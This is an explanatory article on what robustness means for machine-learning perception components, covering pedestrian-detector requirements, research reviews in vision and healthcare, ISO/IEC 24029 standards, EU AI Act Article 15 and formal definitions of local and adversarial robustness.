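# What robustness means for machine-learning perception, and why current requirements are narrow

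## What is machine-learning perception, and what is a robustness requirement?

Machine-learning perception is the use of software trained on examples to interpret sensor data, such as camera images, distance readings from a lidar (a laser scanner) or chest X-rays. The software outputs a statement about the world, such as "pedestrian at 50 metres" or "tumour in the left lung". The part of a larger system that does this is called the perception component. Its errors can injure people, so engineers and regulators ask for it to be robust. Roughly, they want it to keep working when conditions change, but there is no generally agreed exact definition of robustness.

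In an automated car, perception supplies facts about the surroundings, planning software chooses what the car should do, and control software works the steering and brakes. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, split perception into two steps. Sensors turn the scene into data, and an algorithm turns the data into a description that holds only the facts the task needs. For a pedestrian, those facts include position, size, pose and movement. The description omits clothing because planning doesn't use it, although clothing can make the pedestrian easier or harder to detect.

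### Learning from labelled examples

Developers train a perception model on images that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. For object recognition, a person draws a box around each object in each image and gives the box a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car" (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). A training program then runs the images through the model, compares the output with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the difference. Even the small detector that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built into SMIRK, an experimental braking system that runs only in a simulator, has about 7.5 million parameters (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022).

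Developers test a model on labelled images that they kept out of training. Borg and colleagues also used different simulated people for training and testing, so the model could not score well merely by matching people from its training set.

The labels are human judgements, and their quality matters. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a medical model whose errors fell by 30% when its developers changed how the labels were decided. The same three retinal specialists supplied both sets of labels, the first by majority vote and the second by adjudication.

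Classification gives one label to a whole image, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", while detection gives a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers choose a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. With a lower threshold, a pedestrian detector finds more of the real pedestrians but also produces more boxes where there is no pedestrian.

### Counting errors

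To score a detector, someone has to decide when a box is right. The usual measure is the area that the predicted box and the labelled box share, divided by the total area that the two cover. Borg and colleagues accepted a box at 0.5 or more. Within 50 metres of the car, their detector gave these results on 61,845 test images:

| Outcome | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | A box that matches a real pedestrian | 57,877 |
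| False positive | A box with no pedestrian in it, or one that fits too badly | 186 |
| False negative | A pedestrian without a box | 173 |
| True negative | No pedestrian and no box | not counted |

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, which here is 57,877 / (57,877 + 186), or 99.7%. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, which here is 57,877 / (57,877 + 173), also 99.7%.

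Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, and it can be misleading. If 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, a classifier that always answers "no tumour" is 99% accurate and has a recall of zero. Accuracy hardly works for detection, because every patch of empty road without a box would count as a correct answer. Borg and colleagues set a requirement of 93% "accuracy" within 80 metres, but they calculated it as true positives divided by the number of images. This is a reasonable measure, but it differs from accuracy as defined above.

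Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. SMIRK has a second model, an anomaly detector, that rejects images unlike the training data. On the final set of test images, it cut false positives within 50 metres from 178 to 21 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 165 to 2,927. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each error on the road. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but noted that the driver can still brake. The driver has no chance to counteract unnecessary hard braking by the car.

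### A pedestrian at a crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) is a joint study by Bosch and the University of York. It considers an automated car in a British town driving towards a pedestrian crossing 50 metres ahead as someone steps onto it. It starts with a rule for the whole vehicle, which it calls Ego: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." From this it derives a rule for the detector. At 50 metres, the detector must find the pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it, and determine their positions correctly.

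They give 50 metres as the last point at which a car travelling at 60 km/h can decide to stop and still brake comfortably. At the braking rate they assume, the car would stop in about 25 metres, so 50 metres is better read as their chosen decision distance than as a physical limit.

A camera above the rear-view mirror captures the scene as a grid of 1280 by 960 pixels 30 times a second. At 60 km/h, the car moves just over half a metre between images. Each grid goes to the detector, a neural network with one part that proposes regions that might contain an object and another that assigns a class to each region. If all goes well, the detector outputs a box around the pedestrian. The next component compares successive images and ignores any change that lasts for only one of them, so a single miss does no harm. Planning software then calls for a stop, and control software applies the brakes.

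SMIRK has more checks around its detector. When a radar picks up an object, software calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector. When the detector reports a pedestrian, an anomaly detector compares the image with the training data, and a set of rules rejects implausible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. SMIRK sends the brake signal only if the combined confidence passes a threshold.

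### What a requirement has to contain

An engineering requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do or be. SEBoK's *System Requirement (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, quotes an international standard that calls for "measurable system requirements". In practice, a testable requirement specifies a quantity, a limit and the conditions of measurement, so that two people who test the same component should reach the same verdict. A good example from SMIRK is that the detector's false negative rate must not exceed 7% within 50 metres when the radar gives less than four seconds to collision. Borg and colleagues measured a rate of 0.28% on the images in the table above.

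That is a performance requirement, which states how well the component must do its task. A robustness requirement states the range of changes or conditions under which the component must achieve that performance. Gauerhof and colleagues list both kinds for the crossing. To meet the performance requirements, the detector may miss an object in no more than one image in five and must place pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. To meet the robustness requirements, it must perform as required in all the situations the car may meet within its design limits, and also when defined parts of the system fail.

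Even closely related sources differ slightly on whether to define robustness by what the model has learned or by where the system will work. Hawkins and colleagues describe robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble them, and mention flooded roads and sensor failure. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) say that a robustness requirement gives the range of operating conditions in which the expected performance must continue, and they would attach that range to the performance requirement itself.

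In the crossing example, only the performance requirements contain numbers. The robustness requirements refer to those numbers with the phrase "perform as required", which can leave it unclear whether a component passes. SMIRK has a requirement of the same form, which Borg and colleagues checked by sorting the test images into groups. Recall stayed above 99.8% for men, women, walkers and runners, but dropped to 78% for pedestrians partly out of view at the edge of the image, with 169 misses in 778 images. Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met its requirements. The wording doesn't specify whether the 7% limit applies to the average, in which case they are right, or to each kind of situation. In the second case the component fails, unless a half-visible pedestrian counts as outside the camera's view, which the wording also leaves unclear.

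### The older meaning, and why it does not carry over

Long before machine learning became common, programmers called a program robust if it coped with invalid input and with faults in its environment. For example, a booking form should reject the date 31 February with a clear message and keep running. Testers check this by feeding the program malformed data or cutting a connection while it runs. This method depends on a written rule that separates valid input from invalid, and a known correct response to each.

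A camera image offers neither. Any grid of the right size with allowed brightness values is a valid input, whether it shows the crossing in sunshine, in fog, or not at all because the lens cap is on. Software can reject a damaged file, but the file format gives it no basis for rejecting the foggy image.

Nobody has written down the correct output for every grid, either. The National Academies ask "how would one specify that there is a car in an image" and offer no formula. In their account, the data serve as the specification for a learned component, and that specification always has gaps because nobody can collect every possible input. A definition in words still leaves some cases unclear. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. Someone pushing a bicycle clearly qualifies, but a child with one foot on a scooter is harder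 to classify. Labellers may interpret the definition differently, and the model then learns from their inconsistent labels.

The requirement that a detector cope with failing parts retains some of the older meaning of robustness. Shahbeigi and colleagues list scratched lenses, vibrating mounts and electromagnetic interference among the faults of car cameras. But a scratched lens may not trigger an error message. The camera keeps delivering valid images that differ slightly from before, and robustness then depends on how good the detector's bounding boxes still are.

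### Describing what changes

A perturbation is any change to an input whose effect someone wants to study. At the crossing, it could be a raindrop on the lens or fog that a tester digitally adds to a stored photograph. The idea involves comparing an image with an altered version of it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model receives in use. It is a property of whole collections of images, so it can occur without any single image looking odd. Gauerhof and colleagues trained their detector on JAAD, a public set of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. The set contains no British crossings, no fog and nobody with an umbrella. Most of its pedestrians are also very close to the car, whereas the crossing requirement concerns people 50 metres away, who take up far fewer pixels. Even with nothing blocking the view, the detector's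 average miss rate rose from about 8% for pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall to 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall.

The National Academies trace distribution shift to gaps in the training data, differences between simulated and real data, and changes in how often rare cases occur. Their example of the third cause is a medical imaging system that developers train at a university hospital and then install at a hospital that mainly treats military veterans or people from rural areas.

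The operational context is the environment, the state of the system and the task in which the component is used. For the car, it might be a damp road in low sun, a speed of 60 km/h, a slightly misaligned camera, and the task of deciding whether to stop. The task is included because it affects which errors matter. A detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty can still be useful for a traffic survey but might be unacceptable for controlling the brakes.

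The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Gauerhof and colleagues set their ODD as British roads, in daylight, in variable weather. At night the car would be outside this ODD and would have to switch to a safe fallback or hand over to a driver, so the detector need not work in the dark. SMIRK's ODD is much narrower. It covers a rural single-lane road in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. An ODD includes every context that the system should handle, but one as broad as "daylight, variable weather" includes many contexts, and the detector may do well in some and badly in others.

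Suppose the specification for the crossing contains only the sentence "the detector shall be robust". One test team adds faint random noise to stored photographs and reports a pass because the boxes barely move. Another drives to a real crossing on a foggy morning and reports a failure because the detector misses people at 50 metres. The sentence doesn't determine which team is right, because it doesn't specify what the detector must be robust to, how much its output may change, or where the car will be.

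## What do researchers, standards and laws mean by robustness?

Both test teams at the imaginary crossing could find support for their verdicts in the research literature. Some researchers use "robust" for a model that still works when faint noise is added to its input, others for one that still works in fog, and many never say which they mean.

### Computer vision research

In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) asked how researchers define robustness when nobody is attacking the model. They searched an engineering publications database for work dated from January 2012 to July 2021, and separately searched the leading conferences because many relevant papers don't mention vision in their abstracts. They kept 53 studies, each of which proposed a way to make a vision model more robust or tested how robust one was. They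 excluded studies that dealt only with adversarial perturbations, which other reviews already covered. These made up nearly half of the exclusions, although the search terms didn't target them.

Drenkow and colleagues list four common meanings of the word in computer vision:

- a good score on test images that the developers kept out of training
- a score that stays up when someone alters the images
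- a good score on images from the same source as the training data or from a different one
- resistance to adversarial perturbations

A model can be robust in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a detector might stay just as accurate when a tester adds noise to its images, but still miss half of the distant pedestrians in clean images.

Almost none of the 53 studies gave a mathematical definition of robustness. A few offered scores, such as a model's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. These scores give every kind of corruption the same weight, although some are far more common or more dangerous than others. Most studies assumed that a model should not lose performance when the image changes. Drenkow and colleagues point out that this leaves open under which real conditions performance should hold, how bad the image may get before a failure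 is excusable, and whether a mistake with serious consequences counts for more than a harmless one.

When a paper doesn't define robustness, the word's meaning depends on the test used. Of the 53 studies, 38 dealt with image classification and only four with object detection, which is the task at the crossing. Twenty-five looked specifically at sensor effects such as random noise, and nine at environmental effects, mainly lighting and rain. So when a paper from this period calls a model robust, it most likely means that a classifier did better than its rivals on artificially degraded images. The classifier may still have done badly, since in 11 studies accuracy on noisy images fell by more than 20% even with the method that was supposed to help.

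Drenkow and colleagues base their own definition on the causes of an image: the scene and its weather, the sensor, and any later processing such as compression. Each cause has common and rare values, and a robust model handles images in which some cause takes a rare value. If the probabilities of these values change, they call it distribution shift instead. For a street-sign reader built for one region, a rare snowfall there tests robustness, while a move to a country with different signs is distribution shift.

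Applying this distinction requires knowing how likely each condition is, and Drenkow and colleagues accept that in most situations nobody can. Fog at the British crossing, for example, may be rare over a year of driving but common on November mornings. Whether a foggy photograph tests robustness or distribution shift then depends on which period the developers had in mind.

The search ended in 2021, and other researchers have proposed definitions since, including a general one by Freiesleben and Grote. But researchers still use "robustness" in different ways, at least in medicine.

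### Healthcare research

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorts the meanings of robustness in 274 records, selected from 8,585 search results, into eight concepts. Because one record can cover several models, data types or meanings of robustness, the review counts combinations of these, 526 in total.

| Concept | What varies | Example |
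|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | The input, by accident, during capture or processing | A blurred or rotated image |
| Missing data | How much of the input is available | A measurement that is absent for every patient |
| Label noise | The reliability of the training labels | Experts who disagree about a diagnosis |
| Imbalanced data | How many examples each outcome has | COVID-19 data in which 11% of patients died |
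| Feature extraction and selection | The measurements that developers derive or choose | Image features that change with ultrasound contrast |
| Model specification and learning | Choices made in building and training the model | Different training settings |
| External data and domain shift | The population, hospital or equipment | A different CT scanner or radiation dose |
| Adversarial attacks | The input, on purpose, to change the answer | An altered image of a cancerous lesion |

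Input perturbations were the most common concept, at 27% of the combinations, and imbalanced data the least common, at 3%. How often each concept appeared depended heavily on the type of data. Adversarial attacks appeared in 22% of the combinations that used images and 7% of those that used physiological signals such as heart traces. Only one study tried them on clinical notes. Balendran and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' aim, which is to leave the input looking the same to a person. That aim makes much more sense for a scan than for a table of blood results.

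Missing data appeared in 20% of the combinations that used clinical records, which usually have gaps. Label noise appeared in 23% of those that used images. Feature extraction and selection appeared in 33% of those where developers first reduce an image to a set of measurements, and in 22% of those that used "omics" data, which measure genes, proteins and other molecules in bulk. Work on omics data covered only five of the eight concepts.

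Several of the concepts have little to do with the conditions a finished product will meet. Label noise, imbalanced data and training settings mainly affect how well developers can build a model. A developer can show that the results barely change under different training settings and call the model robust, and a hospital may take this to mean the model will work on the hospital's scanner. Balendran and colleagues point out that model developers deal with the variation in training, while patients, clinicians and operators are more likely to encounter a model in a setting it wasn't trained for.

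Whether a model counts as robust also depends on how testers combine results. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, a paper on large general-purpose medical models, separates average-case robustness from worst-case robustness. A tumour classifier could do well on average across ten scanners but fail badly on one. The SMIRK requirement doesn't specify whether average-case or worst-case robustness is required.

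### "Under any circumstances"

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, jointly defined robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2021). According to a note below the definition, the document mostly concerns changes in the input data, but the wording is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure.

No camera-based system can do this. With the lens cap on, or at midnight on an unlit road, the image may contain no information about the pedestrian, and training cannot supply it. Engineers normally limit the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. The operational design domain for the crossing study excludes night, so the detector could satisfy every requirement in that study and still not be robust in the ISO/IEC sense.

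A second standard, ISO/IEC 25059, lists the qualities to look for in an AI system and treats robustness as part of reliability. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its "functional correctness" under any circumstances, as reproduced by arc42, an online reference on software quality. The committee avoided the word "performance" because software engineers use it for speed. But according to the same standard, quoted on another arc42 page, *ISO/IEC 25059*, AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

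Strictly speaking, these two statements are compatible. A detector that found exactly 95% of pedestrians in sun, fog and darkness would maintain its level of correctness without always being correct. No real detector behaves like this. Even SMIRK, in its narrow simulated environment, did much worse on pedestrians at the edge of the image.

The newer definition can be read more charitably. "Degree" suggests a scale, with "any circumstances" as an ideal that no system reaches. The definition would then need a way to measure how far along the scale a system is, and it doesn't include one. An older definition for systems in general, published by ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE in 2010, has the same form but does name the kinds of problem a system may face. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* reproduces it as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or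 stressful environmental conditions".

The ISO/IEC definition of robustness covers two kinds of hazard that car safety standards treat separately. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults, such as a failed camera. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a fault, because the function is not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses people in low sun. If a supplier promises a carmaker a "robust" detector, the carmaker still has to ask whether the promise covers broken cameras, low sun or both.

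### The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of model used in most machine-learning perception. All three parts narrow "any circumstances" to something testable.

Part 1, the 2021 document with the definition, is a technical report, so it provides background and sets no requirements. It divides the methods of assessment into three groups:

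- Statistical methods measure performance on chosen data. A tester might compare a detector's recall on clear and foggy images.
- Formal methods use mathematical proof. A tester might try to prove that no change in brightness below some limit can alter the output for a given image.
- Empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. A tester might drive the car to the crossing and watch.

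The assessment starts when someone states the robustness goals and chooses the measures. The tester then plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goals. ISO/IEC describes this evaluation as case-specific and concedes that each method gives only a partial indicator of robustness.

Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full international standard, covers formal methods. The tester writes the network as a mathematical function, states a property it should have, and runs a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A local property concerns one known image. For example, if the network correctly labels a photograph as a car, it should still do so after a rotation of up to five degrees. A global property must hold for every possible input. Local properties are more common because they are easier to specify,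 but proving one for a photograph doesn't guarantee that it holds for any other photograph.

Part 2 also uses a concept that the definition lacks, the domain, which is the set of inputs that the network may receive. The developer describes the domain by attributes of the environment, and ISO/IEC calls robustness "inseparable from the domain". For example, the domain of a system that detects faces might require faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% visible, with a camera no more than 30 degrees above the face or 20 degrees below. Tying robustness to a domain limits it to the circumstances that the developer has listed, whereas the definition covers "any circumstances".

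Part 2 defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change. The note under the definition reverses this, probably by mistake, by describing a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input change is informative.

Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated it as a draft in December 2025, and the British standards body published the same draft in February 2026 (BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026)). The draft repeats the words "under any circumstances" and then divides robustness into two kinds. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, while out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions outside it or a different mix of the same conditions. For a system that transcribes German as spoken in Germany, background noise is an in-domain problem and an Austrian speaker is out of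 distribution. A user group that is 80% male is also a matter of out-of-distribution robustness if developers expected equal numbers of men and women.

Drenkow and colleagues would disagree about the last two examples, because they classify a changed mix of inputs as distribution shift, which they treat as separate from robustness. The draft also gives reduced image clarity as an example of distribution shift, while Drenkow and colleagues classify an unclear image as a corruption.

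Under the draft, an organisation has to write down the intended domain and the kind of robustness it is assessing, and set a threshold in advance based on the task and context of use. One method compares performance in normal and unusual conditions, and the system counts as robust in that respect if the drop is below the threshold. Suppose one detector finds 95% of pedestrians in clear weather and 85% in fog, while a second finds 70% and 65%. With a threshold of seven percentage points, the second detector passes and the first fails, although the first finds more people in both conditions. This follows from defining robustness as maintaining a level of performance, whatever that level is. A requirement like the one for the crossing avoids the problem by setting a fixed level for all the listed conditions.

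ISO/IEC also allows a system to achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as handing control to a human operator when it detects that conditions have become too difficult. The tester may then assess how reliably the system detects those conditions. On this view, a detector that is useless in fog can be part of a robust system if the system detects the fog and the operator is ready. Few of the researchers whom Drenkow and colleagues reviewed would have used "robust" that way.

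### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made robustness a legal duty. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as some of those used in healthcare, education and law enforcement. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after it reaches the market, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training.

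"Errors, faults and inconsistencies" is close to the older software meaning of robustness. For a perception component, the phrase covers the failed camera well enough, but it is less clear that it covers fog, which is neither an error nor a fault. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds unexpected situations. Fog might be one of those, though probably not in places where it is common, such as Britain.

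The article contains no measures or thresholds. It doesn't specify what level is "appropriate" for a tumour classifier, or whether to judge it by the average or the worst case. According to the Act, benchmarks and measurement methods are still missing, and the Commission is to work with others to develop them.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Article 2 exempts high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU laws, including vehicle approval law, from most of the Act, including Article 15. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under vehicle law. The requirements in Article 15 will therefore apply to a pedestrian detector for automatic braking only in whatever form the vehicle rules adopt them.

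The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow them, but authorities assume that a provider that does has met the corresponding legal duty, which is called a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, accepted the request in May 2023 with a deadline of 30 April 2025. By the time Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the expected date had slipped to early 2026.

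Tamponi and colleagues surveyed the work programme and found little that was specific to particular uses. The programme included a draft "AI trustworthiness framework" (EN 18229), which covers robustness among several subjects, and two specifications for computer vision and language models. CEN has also adopted some international documents unchanged, including the general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (2023), and Part 1 of the 24029 series. Part 1 is a technical report, and following it gives no presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard at one point.

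They also suggest that copyright keeps researchers from using the official definitions, since most standards are not freely available. This may be part of the explanation, but the free preview of Part 1 includes the definition of robustness, so researchers who use another definition may just find the phrase "any circumstances" unhelpful.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues attribute the vagueness to treating robustness as a fixed property of a system. They argue that the word means little until someone has answered two questions.

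The first is robustness of what, meaning which aspect of performance has to stay stable. A filter that selects safe videos for children should have high precision, because one harmful video among the results is worse than several harmless ones left out. A shop that wants to catch thieves may prefer high recall and accept false alarms. If a requirement specifies only stable performance, the developer of either system can't tell which measure to protect. At the crossing, a detector could keep its recall in fog by reporting every dark shape as a pedestrian, but the car would then also brake for objects such as bushes.

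The second question is which changes the system has to withstand. Tamponi and colleagues say the answer depends on the use case, the data and the type of model. In their view, adversarial attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Blur matters for images and typing errors for text.

They illustrate the point with two published studies that use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. In the first, on kidney cancer, researchers trained a model on tissue slides from one collection and tested it on slides from the University of Aachen. They tested its robustness with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, on tuberculosis, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays, without any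 attacks. Both groups measured how well the model separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the change, and Tamponi and colleagues treat both studies as tests of robustness.

The comparison shows how different two robustness tests can be. It is weaker evidence that the two contexts called for different tests.

The researchers' interests may explain much of the difference. The kidney model also had to work on slides from a new source, so distribution shift was a problem for it too. A hospital buying either model would want to know how well it works with that hospital's equipment and patients.

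Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General ("horizontal") standards would set shared terms and principles for all AI systems. Below them, standards for each domain, such as medical imaging, would list the perturbations that matter there, with their causes and possible remedies, and link them to the stages of a system's life. The standards bodies would also keep a public repository of recommended tests, measures and benchmarks, where companies could propose new methods and share experience. This would keep the guidance current while the formal text is being revised. The repository would also point to sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can try out a system in near-real conditions.

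### The case for one definition

In a 2024 report that Tamponi and colleagues discuss, the Commission's Joint Research Centre instead asks for a small number of horizontal requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. The horizontal requirements should still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide a provider's choice of tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They point out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies allows more detail. It permits specifications for particular domains and uses, and calls for at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

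There are still good reasons to want a single definition. The Act applies to every sector, and a company that sells image analysis to both hospitals and factories would rather work with one meaning of the word than two. A small set of standards is also quicker to write and easier to maintain, as Tamponi and colleagues acknowledge, and the European bodies missed their deadline even without writing a separate standard for each domain. However, a vocabulary can include more than one meaning, as ISO/IEC (2022) did by keeping several definitions of some trustworthiness terms for different domains. This acknowledges that the domains differ but leaves the reader to choose a definition.

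The draft of Part 3 suggests how a horizontal standard could account for context without listing every context. It tells developers to describe the domain, name the perturbations, choose a measure, set a threshold and justify it. The same procedure works for a tumour classifier and a pedestrian detector, and it requires the developer to answer both of Tamponi and colleagues' questions. This weakens their argument that general standards have to be empty.

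It does not answer their worry about arbitrary choices, because the developer chooses which conditions to test and how much performance may drop. The maker of a pedestrian detector could test only in light mist, allow a large drop in recall, give reasons for both decisions and pass. A standard for driving could instead specify the density of the fog and the lowest acceptable recall at 50 metres, so that every manufacturer faces the same test.

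## How has robustness been defined mathematically?

Most mathematical definitions of robustness require one thing to stay nearly the same while another changes. They differ in what must stay the same, what changes, and how much change they allow. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives a general definition of this form, and most of the narrower definitions can be read as special cases of it.

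### The general form

The definition has four parts:

- The target is what has to stay stable, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector finds.
- The modifier is what changes, such as the weather.
- The domain is the set of changes that count, such as any fog in which a driver can still see 100 metres.
- The tolerance is how far the target may move, such as five percentage points.

A target is robust to a modifier if no change in the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

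for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here T is the target, M the modifier, m one particular state of the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance, which is zero or more. The expression "T | do(M = m)" is the target's value when someone sets the modifier to m, and d measures its distance from the original value. If a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in clear weather and at least 90% in every fog in the domain, it is robust with a tolerance of five percentage points. A drop to 89% at even one fog density would exceed that tolerance.

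The "do" comes from research on causation, where it distinguishes setting something from observing it. Foggy days may also have fewer pedestrians and slower traffic, so comparing them with clear days mixes several effects. With "do", the comparison is between the same scenes with and without fog. Nobody has to make the change, as long as the target would stay stable if someone did.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that researchers use the word "robustness" so differently because they want robustness for different purposes. They reject the idea that the word covers unrelated phenomena, and support this by applying their form, which has a target and a modifier, to a wide range of cases. The target can be a model's performance, and the modifier can be a new X-ray machine, an attacker who alters images, or people's reactions to the model. For example, patients who distrust a triage algorithm may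 avoid the hospital that uses it, which changes the mix of patients. The target can also be a single prediction or a tool's explanation of one.

They also reject the idea that some other concept could replace robustness:

- Extrapolation concerns inputs outside the range of the training data, but assumes that the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Robustness also covers changes in that relation. For example, a dry cough was a clearer sign of COVID-19 in 2020 than in late 2022.
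- Generalisation, in the usual narrow sense, means good performance on new data from the same source as the training data. It doesn't cover a change of source.
- Uncertainty quantification weights each possible state by how likely it is. Robustness gives every state in the domain the same standing, so one unlikely failure is enough to break it.

The argument about unrelated phenomena is the weakest of these. It shows that the form is general enough to fit all the cases, but such a general form also fits things that have little in common with them, such as a hotel room whose price stays within five pounds all year. The argument still supports a more modest and useful conclusion, that anyone who calls a model robust can be asked to name a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. Tamponi and colleagues, who asked "robustness of what" and "to what", build on this account.

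### The same answer near one image

The most common way to fill in the form is local robustness. An image is a long list of pixel values, so it is possible to measure the distance between two images. A classifier is locally robust at an image if it gives the same class to every image within a set distance:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x)

In this formula, x is the original image, x′ is a changed one, f(x) is the class the model assigns to x, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images. The limit on that distance, ε, is the radius of a "ball" around x. One common distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Another is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest barely change. In terms of the general form, the target is the class, the modifier is the image, the domain is the ball, and the tolerance is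 zero.

An engineer can replace the distance with a measure that suits the task better. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a "threat function", which assigns a threat level to each change to a given image. The model must then keep its answer for all changes below a chosen level. The paper stresses that this property measures stability, not correctness. The same is true of the formula above, so a model that calls a pedestrian a bush throughout the ball is locally robust there.

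These definitions depend heavily on the radius. *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) omits it and calls a classification robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point, meaning a region that extends at least some distance in every direction, however small. If a network's scores change smoothly with the pixels and distance has its ordinary meaning, every image with a single top-scoring class is robust in this sense, even if a change of one billionth would flip the answer. Pichler and Tagliaferri aim to provide a logic for reasoning about robust regions, for example about whether the region where "stop sign" is stable lies inside the region where "road sign" holds. To serve as a safety requirement, the definition would need a minimum size for the neighbourhood.

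### Unchanged or correct?

A pedestrian detector should give the right answer when its input is altered, not just the same answer as before. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature, which differ in what they compare the model's new answer with. Here, h(x) is the model's answer for input x, and c(x) is the true label.

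| Name | The change succeeds as an attack if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the new answer differs from the old answer | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
| Corrupted instance | the new answer differs from the original image's true label | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error region | the new answer differs from the changed image's true label | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

All three definitions agree if the model was right about the original image and the change doesn't alter the true label. Otherwise they can disagree. For example, if a model misses a tumour in a scan and a little noise makes it answer "tumour", only the prediction-change definition counts this as a failure. If someone adds strokes to a handwritten 7 until it is plainly a 9, and the model answers 9, only the error-region definition counts that answer as correct.

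Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that always identifies real mistakes. It is also the hardest to test because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, true labels for the changed images are usually unavailable. That paper instead uses the corrupted-instance definition, which requires testers to keep the changes small or harmless enough that the original label still applies.

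The choice also affects what mathematicians can prove. Diochnos and colleagues considered inputs made of n zeros and ones, with every combination equally likely. They showed that for any classifier that is wrong on 1% of these inputs, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n digits (about 117 out of 10,000) can cause an error on half of them. They don't claim that this holds for photographs, which don't resemble random digits.

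No such result could hold for every classifier under the prediction-change definition. A classifier that always answers "no tumour" can be wrong on only 1% of inputs, and no attack can change its answer. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) avoids this case by defining prediction-change robustness only for non-constant classifiers.

### Limits on how far the output may move

A network computes a score for each class before it names one, and a definition can limit how far these scores move. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compares four properties that a program might try to prove about a network. In the table, s(x) is the list of scores, y is the true class and s(x)ᵧ is the score of that class. Each condition must hold for every x′ within distance ε of x.

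| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the true class y has the highest score in s(x′) |
| Strong classification robustness | s(x′)ᵧ ≥ η |
| Standard robustness | ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖s(x′) − s(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ |

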